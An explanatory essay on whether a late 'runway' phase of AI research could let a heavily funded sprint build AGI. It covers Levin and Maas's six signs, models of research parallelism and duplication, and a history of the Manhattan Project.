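# Runway periods before transformative AI: how a late phase of planned, fast progress would differ from earlier AI research

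## What is a runway to transformative AI, and how would it differ from earlier research?

A runway is a possible late phase of artificial intelligence (AI) research. By then the key theory exists, and the remaining problems are clear enough that a very large project could build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within several years. AGI is AI at least as capable as humans across essentially all cognitive work. Nobody knows whether a runway will occur. If it does, the date of AGI will depend much more than before on how much somebody chooses to spend.

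John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas set out the idea of a runway in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020). They argued that AGI may at some point be well enough understood in theory that a massively funded engineering effort could reach it years sooner than research at the ordinary pace. Their model was the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. They thought that spending even 40% of American national income would probably not have turned the physics of 1932 into a bomb by 1935.

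Levin and Maas conceded a good deal to critics of the comparison with the bomb. AI research in 2020 was open, while the bomb project was secret, and AI's basic science was probably much less mature than nuclear physics was just before the project began. They argued that neither difference would necessarily last. More recently, Gibbons (2026) contends in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. But the idea of a runway relies on only a small part of the analogy, which is that a problem can change, as building the bomb did, from one where extra money hardly helps to one where extra money largely determines when it is solved.

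### The goal, the roadmap and the sprint

A roadmap is an ordered list of defined sub-problems whose solutions would together achieve the goal, so the definition of the goal matters more than it usually does in arguments about AI. Levin and Maas wanted a target about as clear as detonating a bomb or landing a man on the moon. AGI is not obviously that clear. Writers often conflate it with "superintelligence" and "strong AI", according to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a critical study that also cites the AI Now Institute's description of AGI as "purely a marketing term". Whether or not that description is fair, researchers will struggle to agree on a list of steps if they cannot agree on what would count as finishing.

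Transformative AI is a different kind of target. The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky used the term in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. So a system counts as AGI because of what it can do, and as transformative AI because of what happens to society. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, prefer the second term because AI could change society enormously without matching humans at everything. They also complain that people use it loosely, and they propose a scale:

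- Narrowly transformative AI irreversibly changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war.
- Transformative AI, in their middle sense, irreversibly changes most important parts of life, as electricity did.
- Radically transformative AI changes the basic measures of human progress, as the industrial revolution did. This is the level that Karnofsky had in mind, and the usual meaning of "transformative AI" in discussions of runways.

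Transformative AI could arrive without AGI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone describe a route on which many separate AI services together perform most economically relevant tasks, though no single system is human-level. A government might then have a workable plan for transforming its economy but none for building AGI. Levin and Maas wrote about AGI, so their argument applies to transformative AI only if there is also a roadmap for transformative AI.

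A sprint project is a very large, urgent effort to finish during a runway. Because a runway is a condition of the science and a sprint is a decision, either can occur without the other. A runway could pass unnoticed, with everyone spending at the usual rate, or a government could start a sprint because it wrongly believed that the science was ready. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects a government project to begin as leading scientists, executives and officials form a consensus that AGI is close, much as the Manhattan Project began once most of the relevant scientists thought a bomb was possible. This is a looser trigger than a runway, because people can agree that AGI is close without having a list of the problems still to solve.

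Levin and Maas admitted that there is no clear threshold for size and offered rough yardsticks. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each took about 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) at their peaks, equivalent to about $80 billion a year in the 2020 economy. Big science projects cost far less. The Human Genome Project cost the equivalent of $400 million a year, the Large Hadron Collider about $475 million a year to build, and the ITER fusion reactor a little under $2 billion a year. Even the International Space Station cost only $11–15 billion a year. Training GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, cost less still, at an estimated $12 million of computing.

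By their second, relative yardstick, a sprint would have 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, which they considered effectively beyond the private sector and plausible only for several of the richest states. Such a project would shorten a path of a decade or more to about 3.5 years (the length of the Manhattan Project) or at most 8 (Apollo). Because computing needs less concentrated infrastructure than experimental physics, a state could spread the work over many sites or covertly support private companies, rather than build a single secret site. The combination of massive funding and strategic urgency would make the project a sprint.

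The two measures of size agreed well enough in 2020, when AI projects were small, but they no longer do. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues write that frontier AI companies are deploying more capital, as a fraction of US GDP, than the Manhattan Project and Apollo combined. Much of this capital pays for data centres that also serve customers, so not all of it should count as research towards AGI. Still, private companies have passed a level of spending that Levin and Maas associated only with states, and ten times the present level would take a far larger share of the economy than either historical project did.

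### Runway and takeoff

A runway comes before a takeoff and ends at AGI. A takeoff is the rise from roughly human-level AI, or from AI that automates much research, to far more capable AI. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* explains that the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures it in clock time, from a system at about human level to one vastly more intelligent than all of present humanity combined. In his scheme, summarised in *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to his book, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a fast one can be over within minutes.

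```
                 key theory                  AGI          superintelligence
                   in hand
                      |                       |                   |
earlier research -----|------- runway --------|                   |
takeoff (Bostrom)     |                       |---- takeoff ------|
takeoff (20% to 100%) |           |- takeoff -|                   |
```

The bottom line of the diagram shows a takeoff, which Open Philanthropy, a US foundation, defines as the time between AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that can readily automate all of them. Full automation also requires enough computing power to run all the copies of the AI, so it might come somewhat after AGI. A takeoff defined this way would overlap the last part of a runway.

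A runway differs from a takeoff in timing, but the difference in cause matters more. Progress speeds up on a runway because people decide to put in more money, machines and staff, whereas it speeds up during a takeoff because AI systems do the research and each generation helps to build a better one. The speed-ups also differ in size. A sprint that cut a ten-year path to 3.5 years would make progress about three times faster. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion, the dramatic form of takeoff, as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They calculate that the pace could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation of AI research. The calculation uses central estimates, drawn from limited historical data, of how far growth in research effort outweighs diminishing returns. It assumes that returns stay at those levels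 and that no other bottleneck appears, so it is more an illustration of scale than a forecast.

Bostrom defines the crossover as the point at which most of the inputs to further improvement come from the AI itself, and he places it after human level. If he is right, even the first part of a takeoff would still depend mainly on human effort, and a project that had worked at high speed to reach AGI could keep up that pace for a while afterwards.

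By late 2026 some evidence suggested that AI labour was already speeding up AI research. Four researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that development there, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues against this view in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, citing data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, where the systems manage much shorter tasks than forecasts of an imminent takeoff assume. If METR is even partly right, AI systems already account for some of the speed-up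 in AI research, and anyone who observes it has to ask how much comes from them and how much from larger budgets.

### What would change on a runway

For most of the history of AI, a government that wanted AGI sooner had nothing sensible to spend money on. Levin and Maas suggest that before Alan Turing published "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" in 1950, the amount of resources was probably almost irrelevant because nobody had yet formulated the problem.

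By 1983 the problem had a name and a research community, and DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tried to speed up progress. Its Strategic Computing Initiative spent about $100 million a year until 1993 trying to build something like AGI, but failed. Levin and Maas read the episode as a sprint without a runway, because the agency had only a primitive understanding of what AGI would involve and misjudged how near it was. Wider enthusiasm for AI also collapsed after the boom of the 1980s, as it had after the first boom, which began in the 1950s. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention both of these "AI winters" and note that people still disagree about whether there will be a third.

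GPT-3, released in 2020, is harder to classify. It improved on earlier models largely by making a known kind of model bigger, so money had clearly begun to matter. But researchers disagreed about whether making models even bigger would lead to AGI.

The table sets these earlier conditions against those of a runway.

| | Earlier AI research | A runway to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Central questions are open, and some probably have no clear formulation yet | The key breakthroughs exist, and the remaining questions are well formulated |
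| Choice of methods | Rival approaches compete, and nobody can show which of them leads to AGI | Teams try several known approaches to each defined sub-problem in parallel |
| What limits progress | New ideas, often from a small number of researchers | Computing power, data, engineers, and the time that experiments take |
| Funding | Small by the standards of state projects, since a huge increase has no clear use | Very large and urgent, with a purpose for each part of the budget |
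| Openness | Researchers publish most of what they find | States and companies gain much more from secrecy |
| Value of a forecast | A record of expert opinion, with errors that may run to decades | An estimate of the date for a given budget, of direct use to whoever decides on the budget |

A runway is defined by changes in theory, methods and the limits on progress, so if these have not changed, there is no runway. The entries on funding and openness are predictions about how people would react, and people may behave the same way for other reasons. A company can stop publishing to protect a product, and investors can invest heavily in AI because they expect today's systems to earn money. Secrecy and heavy spending alone are therefore weak evidence of a runway, although Levin and Maas list the behaviour of well-informed actors among the six signs they would watch.

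Forecasts would also change on a runway. Around 2020, a large proportion of AI researchers expected human-level AI within four or five decades, and a minister could do very little with that information. On a runway, a forecast would link the date to spending, for example "about four years at $80 billion a year, about twelve at the present rate" (the numbers are invented). Such a forecast can change the date it predicts, because a government that believes it may decide to pay for the faster schedule.

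### Three scenarios, as they looked in 2020

Levin and Maas considered three possibilities and thought it most likely that a runway still lay ahead of AI research. On this view, the progress of the 2010s did not imply that scaling up existing techniques would produce general intelligence. Researchers might still have to discover some basic components of human thought, or might deeply misunderstand some essential aspect of intelligence. Decades of steady work could solve such problems, but until then nobody would have a plan that engineers could carry out.

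Researchers might also have been on the runway already without noticing. The computer scientist Rich Sutton had argued in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that exploit more computing tend to outperform others in the end, and OpenAI was acting on a similar belief. If that was correct, GPT-3 fell short of human performance mainly because it was too small, and a fairly straightforward increase in its size, training data and computing would lead to AGI, "whether this would come at the level of GPT-5 or GPT-12". In that case, either governments had missed an opportunity to overtake OpenAI, or at least one of them had seen it and begun a sprint in secret.

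This scenario does not fit the definition of a runway perfectly. Under that definition, researchers understand the problem well enough to divide it up, but a recipe for making models larger might work without anyone understanding why. Levin and Maas allow for this when they say that scaling would still raise theoretical challenges, of the kind that a large number of well-paid computer scientists could confidently expect to solve. That seems a reasonable way to loosen the definition, but the argument then depends on how reliable the recipe is and whether it keeps working all the way to AGI. A person can doubt either of these while accepting every result achieved so far.

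In the remaining scenario there is no runway, and no roadmap ever appears. Researchers build the hardware and most of the software for AGI without knowing that they are sufficient. Then a single discovery, perhaps in mathematics or neuroscience, makes them work and takes almost no resources to apply. A sprint before the discovery would have achieved little, because nobody could have known what to look for. Nor could anyone have confirmed in advance that this was the scenario they were in, because only the sudden arrival of AGI would prove it.

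Levin and Maas thought this would be surprising. The Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project, the Large Hadron Collider and the LIGO gravitational-wave detector all reached their goals through large-scale engineering, and they saw no compelling reason to expect AGI to be different. This is the weakest step in their argument, because all five are famous as large engineering projects and the list was almost bound to support their conclusion. A fair test would start with hard scientific problems in general and count how many were solved by a single idea and how many by a large budget.

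There might also be no runway if research needed one unplanned discovery after another right up to the end, with no final stretch of engineering, or if AGI were not something a project could finish. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, the economist Robin Hanson rejects the picture of AGI as an invention that happens at a particular moment and prefers to see AI as an input to the economy, like electricity. On his view, more money could still speed up AI, but there would be no end point for a government to reach first, so the comparison with the bomb would be much weaker.

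Levin and Maas chose between "not yet" and "already" by looking at what informed people were doing in 2020. Almost no leading laboratory or researcher claimed to have a full engineering roadmap to AGI or said that its theory was complete. Even OpenAI avoided strong public claims that its methods would scale all the way to AGI. No AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, although Amazon, Alphabet, Intel, Microsoft and Apple each spent more than $10 billion a year on research and development and could have paid for much more. The notable investment was Microsoft's $1 billion in OpenAI, announced in 2019 and spread over several years. No state had visibly begun a sprint. Levin and Maas reasoned that AI research was open enough for a secret American or Chinese programme to have at least started persistent rumours.

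This evidence was sensible but indirect. It showed what well-placed people believed, and they could all have been wrong together, as Levin and Maas acknowledged. Each piece of it is also a fact about 2020, so it needs to be tested again against the present.

The position of governments shows why the test must be applied with care. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, according to onepercentrule's *the agi race* (2024). The White House now says on its site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* that the country is in a race for "Super Intelligence" and intends to win it. Its leading programme is the Genesis Mission, dated 24 November 2025, which officials have compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. By the yardsticks of 2020 it is still not a sprint to AGI. The federal commitment is a little over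 $5 billion, according to the Chinese outlet Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), or about a sixteenth of what Levin and Maas had in mind for a single year. The first 278 projects apply AI to fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing, and the aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years.

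## When can more money make research go faster?

A larger budget shortens a research project only if the extra people and machines have something useful to do while everyone else is working. MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide* illustrates this with the task of moving a solid iron cube, one metre on each side. The cube weighs about 16,000 pounds and an average person can lift about 100, so moving it would take the strength of about 150 people. Only about ten can fit around it, so the rest can't help. The guide calls this limit "surface area".

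The team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, wrote the guide for outside research groups, though Levin and Maas, who took the term "surface area" from it, credit the MIRI researcher Abram Demski. MIRI wanted independent groups to think about AI safety so that it would not become the bottleneck, and in its usage each new group adds surface area. Levin and Maas instead treat surface area as a property of the problem, and say it grows as theory advances. On their definition, a government cannot enlarge it just by hiring people, because somebody first has to do the research that breaks the problem into parts.

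### Serial and divisible work

Some research steps have to happen in order. If a team must understand why a method fails before it can design a better one, a second team waiting for the same answer adds very little. Levin and Maas say that a problem with a small surface area may need a sequence of abstract breakthroughs by the best thinkers in a field, and that hiring many new PhDs will probably not get around this. Funders also can't pay for the next step until somebody has formulated it.

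Other steps can be done in parallel. Once physicists had a plan for the atomic bomb, separate groups could work on uranium enrichment, metallurgy and the explosive lenses that compress the core. Most problems mix both kinds of work. Levin and Maas describe a continuum from problems nobody has formulated to problems whose scientific questions have all been answered, where someone only has to build the hardware, feed in the data or reassign existing computers.

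The same limit applies to computers built from many processors working at once. Amdahl (1967) argued against building them, noting that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary production runs were housekeeping on data, which apparently had to be done in sequence. He thought a special-purpose design might halve this share but could hardly cut it to a third of its size, so extra processors would make a computer at most five to seven times faster. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gives the rule as a formula. If s is the serial share of the work, p the parallel share and N the number of processors, the speed-up is 1/(s + p/N). With unlimited processors this becomes 1/s, so a program that is 20% serial can never run more than five times faster.

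Gustafson quoted the formula to dispute how people used it. At Sandia National Laboratories, three physics programs with serial shares of 0.4–0.8% had run 1,016 to 1,021 times faster on 1,024 processors, although Amdahl's law would have limited the speedup to roughly 110 to 200 times. This happened because users give a bigger machine a bigger problem, such as a simulation on a finer grid. The parallel work then grows with the machine, while the serial work hardly grows.

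Gustafson's point applies to a physicist who wants a more detailed answer in the same time. The sponsor of a sprint wants a fixed result sooner, so Amdahl's version is the better guide to a runway. Gustafson's point would become relevant if researchers could use a very large computation in place of a missing idea, because a bigger budget would then reduce the share of the work that must be done in sequence.

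### The cost of adding people

Even divisible work does not speed up in proportion to the number of people doing it. Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book about managing software projects, points out that people and months are interchangeable only when workers don't need to communicate, as in picking cotton. On other tasks, each newcomer needs training, and n workers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may have to coordinate. Ten workers form 45 pairs, and a thousand form almost half a million.

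According to Brooks's law, which Brooks admits is an outrageous oversimplification, adding people to a late software project makes it later. In his example, three programmers have four months for a job, but the first month's work takes them two. By simple arithmetic, two more people would be enough to recover the schedule. But if one of the experienced programmers spends a month training them, the project loses three person-months to unplanned work. The team also has to divide the task again, and the product is as late as if nobody had joined.

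Brooks's law is weaker evidence against sprints than it may seem, because a sprint planned over several years has more time to train new staff than a project two months from its deadline. Brooks also concluded, more usefully here, that a project's length depends on its sequential constraints and that the maximum number of people it can use depends on how many independent subtasks it has.

Economists study a related loss, which occurs when researchers duplicate each other's work. The usual model comes from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Earlier models had predicted that a larger research effort would bring faster growth, and the record of industrialised economies did not bear them out. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write the central equation of his model as

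growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the level of technology, I is the research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.7, doubling the effort makes progress about 62% faster, and if λ is 0.2, only about 15% faster.

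Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call the loss from duplicated research "stepping on toes". It can be accidental, as when two researchers independently discover the same improvement in inkjet printing, or deliberate, as when companies race to patent a faster chip.

Published estimates of λ vary widely. Jones and Williams work back from measured returns on research spending and get a plausible lower bound of about 0.5. They mention an estimate of about 0.2 by the economist Samuel Kortum but doubt it, partly because he used patent counts, which showed no clear trend for most of the twentieth century. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) cites earlier estimates from 0.12 to 0.85. Sequeira and Neves (2020) combined the published estimates statistically in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* and found an average of only about 0.2. They also found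 some evidence of publication bias, and the estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research effort by labour.

Several problems make these numbers hard to trust. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which considers a value of 3/4, notes that λ is hard to separate from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Over the twentieth century the number of researchers and the level of technology rose together, so either could explain why each researcher achieved less. Erdil and colleagues add that economists often do not know which inputs to count. A change in patent law can alter the number of patents without altering the amount of research, and an economist who measured effort by patents would then find a λ that is far too low. In many cases no measure of inputs fits the data significantly better than assuming λ is zero.

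Progress can also jump, which a smooth equation does not describe. Erdil and colleagues plot the efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its efficiency rose through frequent small improvements from 2013, then jumped in 2020 when its developers introduced neural networks.

As a partial theoretical check, Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*, model researchers on a ladder of knowledge. At random moments, each researcher either climbs one rung by innovating or copies a colleague who is higher up. In the best case, everyone always knows who is ahead, so only the leaders innovate and the rest catch up. Even then, the community's speed grows only with the square root of its size (a λ of 0.5), so a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times faster. According to their formula, innovations fall from about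 11% of all actions in a community of 100 to about 1% in a community of 10,000. If researchers do not know who is ahead and copy colleagues at random, the community's speed has a fixed upper limit, however many researchers join.

In this model, however, all researchers work on the same sequence of advances. Dividing a problem into independent parts would create several sequences, and researchers working on one would not need to keep up with everything in the others. The result therefore describes a field with a small surface area better than it describes a runway.

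### A worked example

One formula can combine the effects of serial work and duplication. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a problem would take T = 15 years with present resources, and a share s of that time goes on steps that must happen in order. A sprint multiplies resources by k = 30. Because some effort is duplicated, the divisible work goes only k^λ times faster, with λ = 0.7.

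Time = sT + (1 − s)T / k^λ

Thirty to the power of 0.7 is about 10.8, so the non-serial work goes about 10.8 times faster. If the serial share is 60%, the serial steps still take nine years, the other six years of work shrink to about seven months, and the whole project takes about 9.6 years. If the serial share is 15%, the serial steps take 2.25 years, the rest takes about 1.2, and the total is about 3.4 years, roughly the length of the Manhattan Project. The same budget saves a little over five years in the first case and more than eleven in the second.

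The result also depends on λ, as the table shows for the same 15-year problem and the same 30-fold increase.

| λ | Years if 60% is serial | Years if 15% is serial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.0 | 8.7 |
| 0.5 | 10.1 | 4.6 |
| 0.7 | 9.6 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 2.7 |

If duplication matches the average that Sequeira and Neves found, even a problem that is 85% divisible would take 8.7 years, longer than the eight that Levin and Maas allow for a sprint. A sprint therefore requires both a small serial share and much less duplication than is typical in published estimates.

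A planned sprint may get more from extra money than existing estimates of λ suggest. Those estimates come largely from whole economies, in which competing firms hide their work from each other, whereas a single project could assign its teams to different sub-problems. Much of the money would also buy machines rather than hire people, which would limit the time lost to meetings. On the other hand, a sudden 30-fold expansion would leave little time for training and would push up prices. Erdil and colleagues warn that doubling research spending does not necessarily double the effective effort, because wages may rise and the last researcher hired may be less productive than the average one. A sponsor might therefore have to raise its budget by much more than 30 times to get 30 times the resources. A λ of 0.7 looks optimistic but defensible for a well-run sprint, though nobody has measured λ for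 one.

The gains also diminish quickly. Levin and Maas's range for a sprint runs from ten to a hundred times the resources. With a serial share of 15% and a λ of 0.7, a sprint with ten times the resources would finish the job in about 4.8 years, and one with a hundred times would finish it in about 2.8. No budget could bring the total below 2.25 years, because the serial steps take that long.

### Parallel bets

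So far the example treats every step as certain to succeed. Researchers often face a single obstacle with several possible ways around it, and do not know which will work. Money can save time here even though the obstacle itself is a serial step. If each of n independent approaches has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If five independent approaches each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. A team that tried them one at a time, stopping at the first success, would make 2.8 attempts on average and might need all five. Trying all five at once costs about 80% more on average but takes only as long as one attempt. Returns diminish here too, since five times the effort of a single attempt makes success only 2.8 times as likely.

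This calculation depends on the approaches being independent. Suppose instead that all five rely on one shared assumption, which has an even chance of being true, and that each would then work with a probability of 60%. Each approach still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now only about 49%, and adding more approaches of the same kind could not raise it above 50%. Having to pass several obstacles in a row also lowers the chance of success. A project with an 83% chance of passing each of three obstacles has a chance of about 58% of passing them all.

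### The six signs of a runway

Levin and Maas acknowledge that nobody can measure surface area precisely, but they propose six signs that it has grown large enough for a sprint. Each sign corresponds to something in the calculations above, except the behaviour of key actors.

- Roadmapped sub-problems are the items on a roadmap to AGI. Without such a list nobody can estimate T or s. Drawing it up may also lower s, because it shows which tasks do not have to wait for each other.
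- A known production function is a measured relation between what goes into research and what comes out, for instance how an AI system's performance improves with computing, data and training time. It would show how much a larger k buys, which is the job of λ in the example, and how to divide a budget between hardware, algorithms and data.
- Capital intensity is the extent to which progress depends on equipment that money can buy in any quantity. Hiring twice as many senior researchers does not reliably produce twice as many discoveries. The more the work depends on machines, the closer k comes to the increase in the budget and the higher λ is likely to be.
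- Parallel approaches are several plausible ways past each bottleneck. Their number is n in the formula for bets. The sign also covers sub-problems that separate units can work on at the same time, which means a smaller s.
- Fast feedback means that researchers can test an idea and learn from the result quickly. It shortens each serial step and so reduces sT. If an AI system had to train in the physical world in real time, for example, no budget could make the clock run faster.
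- The behaviour of key actors is indirect evidence, since laboratories and governments know things that they do not publish. A laboratory that suddenly seeks and attracts far more money has probably found a use for it. A government that turns nationalistic about AI research, or starts putting opaque funding into private companies, may believe that a runway has begun.

The list usefully replaces one vague question with six narrower ones, but it includes no method for combining the answers, which can conflict. A field that depends on enormous training runs is capital-intensive, which suggests a large surface area. But if each run takes months, feedback is slow, which suggests a small one. Parallel approaches are also ambiguous. A sprint needs several candidate solutions to one well-defined bottleneck, but several rival theories of how to build AGI suggest that nobody has a roadmap. An outside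 observer could easily mistake one situation for the other.

None of the signs has a threshold either. Levin and Maas call the list "admittedly still rough" and argue that the criteria have to be somewhat vague, because fully concrete ones would already make it clear how close the runway is. This is not quite right, because a threshold can be set without knowing how close the runway is, just as a doctor can decide what temperature counts as a fever before taking anyone's temperature.

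In the worked example, with 30 times the resources and a λ of 0.7, a 15-year problem fits into 3.5 years only if the serial share is below about 16%, and into eight years only if it is below about 49%. These thresholds are hard to apply because nobody knows the serial share of a problem before it is solved. A task that looks ready for engineers may depend on an unanswered scientific question, and the team will usually discover this only after spending the money.

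The behaviour of key actors is the easiest sign to observe and probably the least reliable. Actors can be mistaken, as DARPA was in the 1980s, but Levin and Maas still think that an unusual change of behaviour should make outsiders ask what the actor knows, though it may know nothing special. To argue that one success would justify taking runways seriously, they imagine a future in which states attempt ten sprints and nine are premature. In that future, anyone who treated the start of a sprint as proof of a runway would be wrong nine times out of ten. Levin and Maas also expect that a state might begin a sprint while the science is still uncertain, merely because it fears that a rival could begin one, and its spending would then reflect that fear.

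Levin and Maas suggest that if scientists at leading laboratories conceded that they would not know how to use a vastly larger budget, this would be evidence that surface area is not growing. Such an admission would be more informative than a request for funds, and would deserve more trust, because the scientists making it would have something to lose.

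## What do past crash programmes show?

Nobody can measure the serial share of a problem in advance, so the best evidence about sprints comes from past government attempts to buy a result quickly. The table compares seven such efforts on the same five questions. Costs for the Manhattan Project, Apollo and energy research are in 2008 dollars and come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). The cost of the Human Genome Project is in 2020 dollars, calculated from Levin and Maas's annual figure. The other costs are not adjusted for inflation.

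| Programme | Known at the start | Still unknown | Spent | How long | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Uranium nuclei split and release neutrons; a modest lump of uranium-235 should explode | How to make enough material; how to detonate plutonium | $22 billion | 1942–46 | Two working types of bomb in 1945 |
| Apollo | Rockets could put a person in orbit | How to build a large enough rocket, land on the moon and return | $98 billion | 1960–73 | First landing in 1969, five more by 1972 |
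| Human Genome Project | The structure of DNA and a slow method of reading it | How to read three billion letters cheaply | About $5 billion | 13 years | A nearly complete human sequence |
| Strategic Computing | Programs that did narrow expert tasks | Most of what general intelligence requires | About $1 billion | 1983–93 | No general machine |
| Japan's Fifth Generation | Programming based on formal logic | Whether logic was a route to intelligence | About $400 million | About ten years from 1982 | Working parallel computers that few people wanted |
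| US "war on cancer" | Treatments for a few cancers | What makes a cell cancerous | About $1.6 billion authorised for the first three years | From 1971, with no end date | Better treatments, no general cure |
| US energy research | Several working technologies | How to make the alternatives cheap and clean | $118 billion | 1974–2008 | No single result; generally thought less successful |

### The atomic bomb

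In late 1938 the chemist Otto Hahn told the physicist Lise Meitner about puzzling results with uranium. Over Christmas she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the nuclei were splitting. Each split releases energy and, on average, more than one neutron. Those neutrons can split more nuclei, so a chain reaction was conceivable. But 99.3% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs too many of the neutrons, and for more than a year the arguments against a bomb looked strong.

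Those arguments did not cover pure uranium-235, the rare form that splits easily. In about February 1940, Frisch asked his Birmingham colleague Rudolf Peierls what would happen in a large lump of it (Reed, 2025, *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*). Peierls had already published a formula for the critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction, but had not put numbers into it. Using rough numbers, the two men calculated a critical mass of about 600 grams. They had overestimated how readily uranium-235 splits, so their result was far below the modern figure of about 46 kilograms. In an earlier paper, *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), Reed nevertheless considers their analysis fundamentally sound.

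The mistake made a bomb look much more practical than it was. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940), written for the British government, estimated that about 100,000 separating tubes could produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. At that rate, 600 grams would take six days and 46 kilograms would take about fifteen months. A larger budget probably would not have brought this step forward, since it took only two people, a formula and the right question.

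The British government then appointed a group of physicists, the MAUD Committee, to investigate. The MAUD Committee (1941) reported that it had begun with "more skepticism than belief" and had changed its mind. It described a bomb containing 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235 and a plant, costing about £5 million, that could make enough for three bombs a month. It expected material for the first bomb by the end of 1943 if no entirely unforeseen difficulty arose, and noted that work on the firing mechanism could go on in parallel without causing delay. This was close to a roadmap in Levin and Maas's sense. But the committee admitted that the main principle could not be tested on a small scale, because nothing explodes below the critical mass. The bomb therefore did poorly on fast feedback, one of the six signs of a runway.

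American scientists were less certain. Compton wrote in the 1941 *Report of the Uranium Committee* that the next results would probably justify a large programme but might show that it was not worth the effort. He still recommended immediate intensive work, because an enemy might succeed first. On 6 November a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) told the academy's president that fission explosives might dominate military action within a few years.

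In May 1942 the programme's leaders compared four ways of making bomb material. Three would separate uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, using gaseous diffusion, centrifuges or electromagnets. The fourth would make plutonium, a new element, in a reactor. According to the Department of Energy's *Difficult Choices*, the leaders found no front runner and recommended pursuing all four as fast as possible. People on the project called this a "horse race", according to the Nuclear Museum.

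The American project was lucky not to have simply followed the British plan. The MAUD report had backed gaseous diffusion and dismissed plutonium, electromagnets, centrifuges and thermal diffusion, according to the official history *The Manhattan Project*. The same history describes serious doubt by November 1942 that anyone could make enough reliable nickel barriers for gaseous diffusion before the war ended. Three of the four methods the British had dismissed, all but the centrifuge, contributed to the wartime bombs. The best available plan was right that a bomb was possible but mostly wrong about how to make the material, and the project coped by paying for several methods at once.

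Even some of the basic physics remained open. *Technical Review to August 1944*, a chapter of the official history of the Los Alamos laboratory, lists three possible problems that experiments had not yet ruled out in April 1943. Fast neutrons might release too few new neutrons when they split a nucleus, the delay between splits might be too long, or plutonium might release too few neutrons. The physicists thought all three extremely unlikely. In July 1943 they measured the neutrons from an almost invisible speck of plutonium and found that it released enough, but the government had already decided to build the plutonium works at Hanford.

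The worst surprise came a year later, when reactor-made plutonium turned out to contain plutonium-240. The laboratory had planned to detonate both materials with a gun that fired one piece into another, but plutonium-240 would set off the reaction too early and melt the pieces before they met. On 17 July 1944 the laboratory gave up the plutonium gun. The only alternative was implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. The Department of Energy says implosion looked like a "long shot" at that point.

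Seth Neddermeyer had already worked on implosion in relative obscurity, and the laboratory had raised its priority in October 1943 after theorists realised how strongly a fast implosion would compress the metal. But the engineers had organised their work around the gun and could not switch to implosion quickly. Early photographs showed jets of metal running ahead of the main mass, and some researchers wondered whether these were optical illusions. Robert Oppenheimer, the director, reorganised the laboratory around implosion. The plutonium bomb worked at its first test on 16 July 1945, one day short of a year after the gun was abandoned.

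Levin and Maas include the explosive lenses for implosion among the sub-problems that made the bomb ready for engineers, but in 1942 nobody knew that the plutonium bomb would need them. So a runway can contain a serious research problem that is missing from the roadmap, at least if the project has another way to reach its goal. The Manhattan Project had one because the simpler uranium gun still worked.

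The Manhattan Project's cost estimates were much less accurate than its physics. The Congressional Research Service gives an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944 and a final cost of $2.2 billion by 1946, about fifteen times as much. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, compares the final cost with a later guess of $400 million and still finds a fivefold overrun. This suggests that a sponsor who pays for an AGI sprint based on an early estimate should expect the final cost to be far higher. About 80% of the money went to the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford and 4% to Los Alamos, which fits the idea that spending on a runway goes mostly on equipment.

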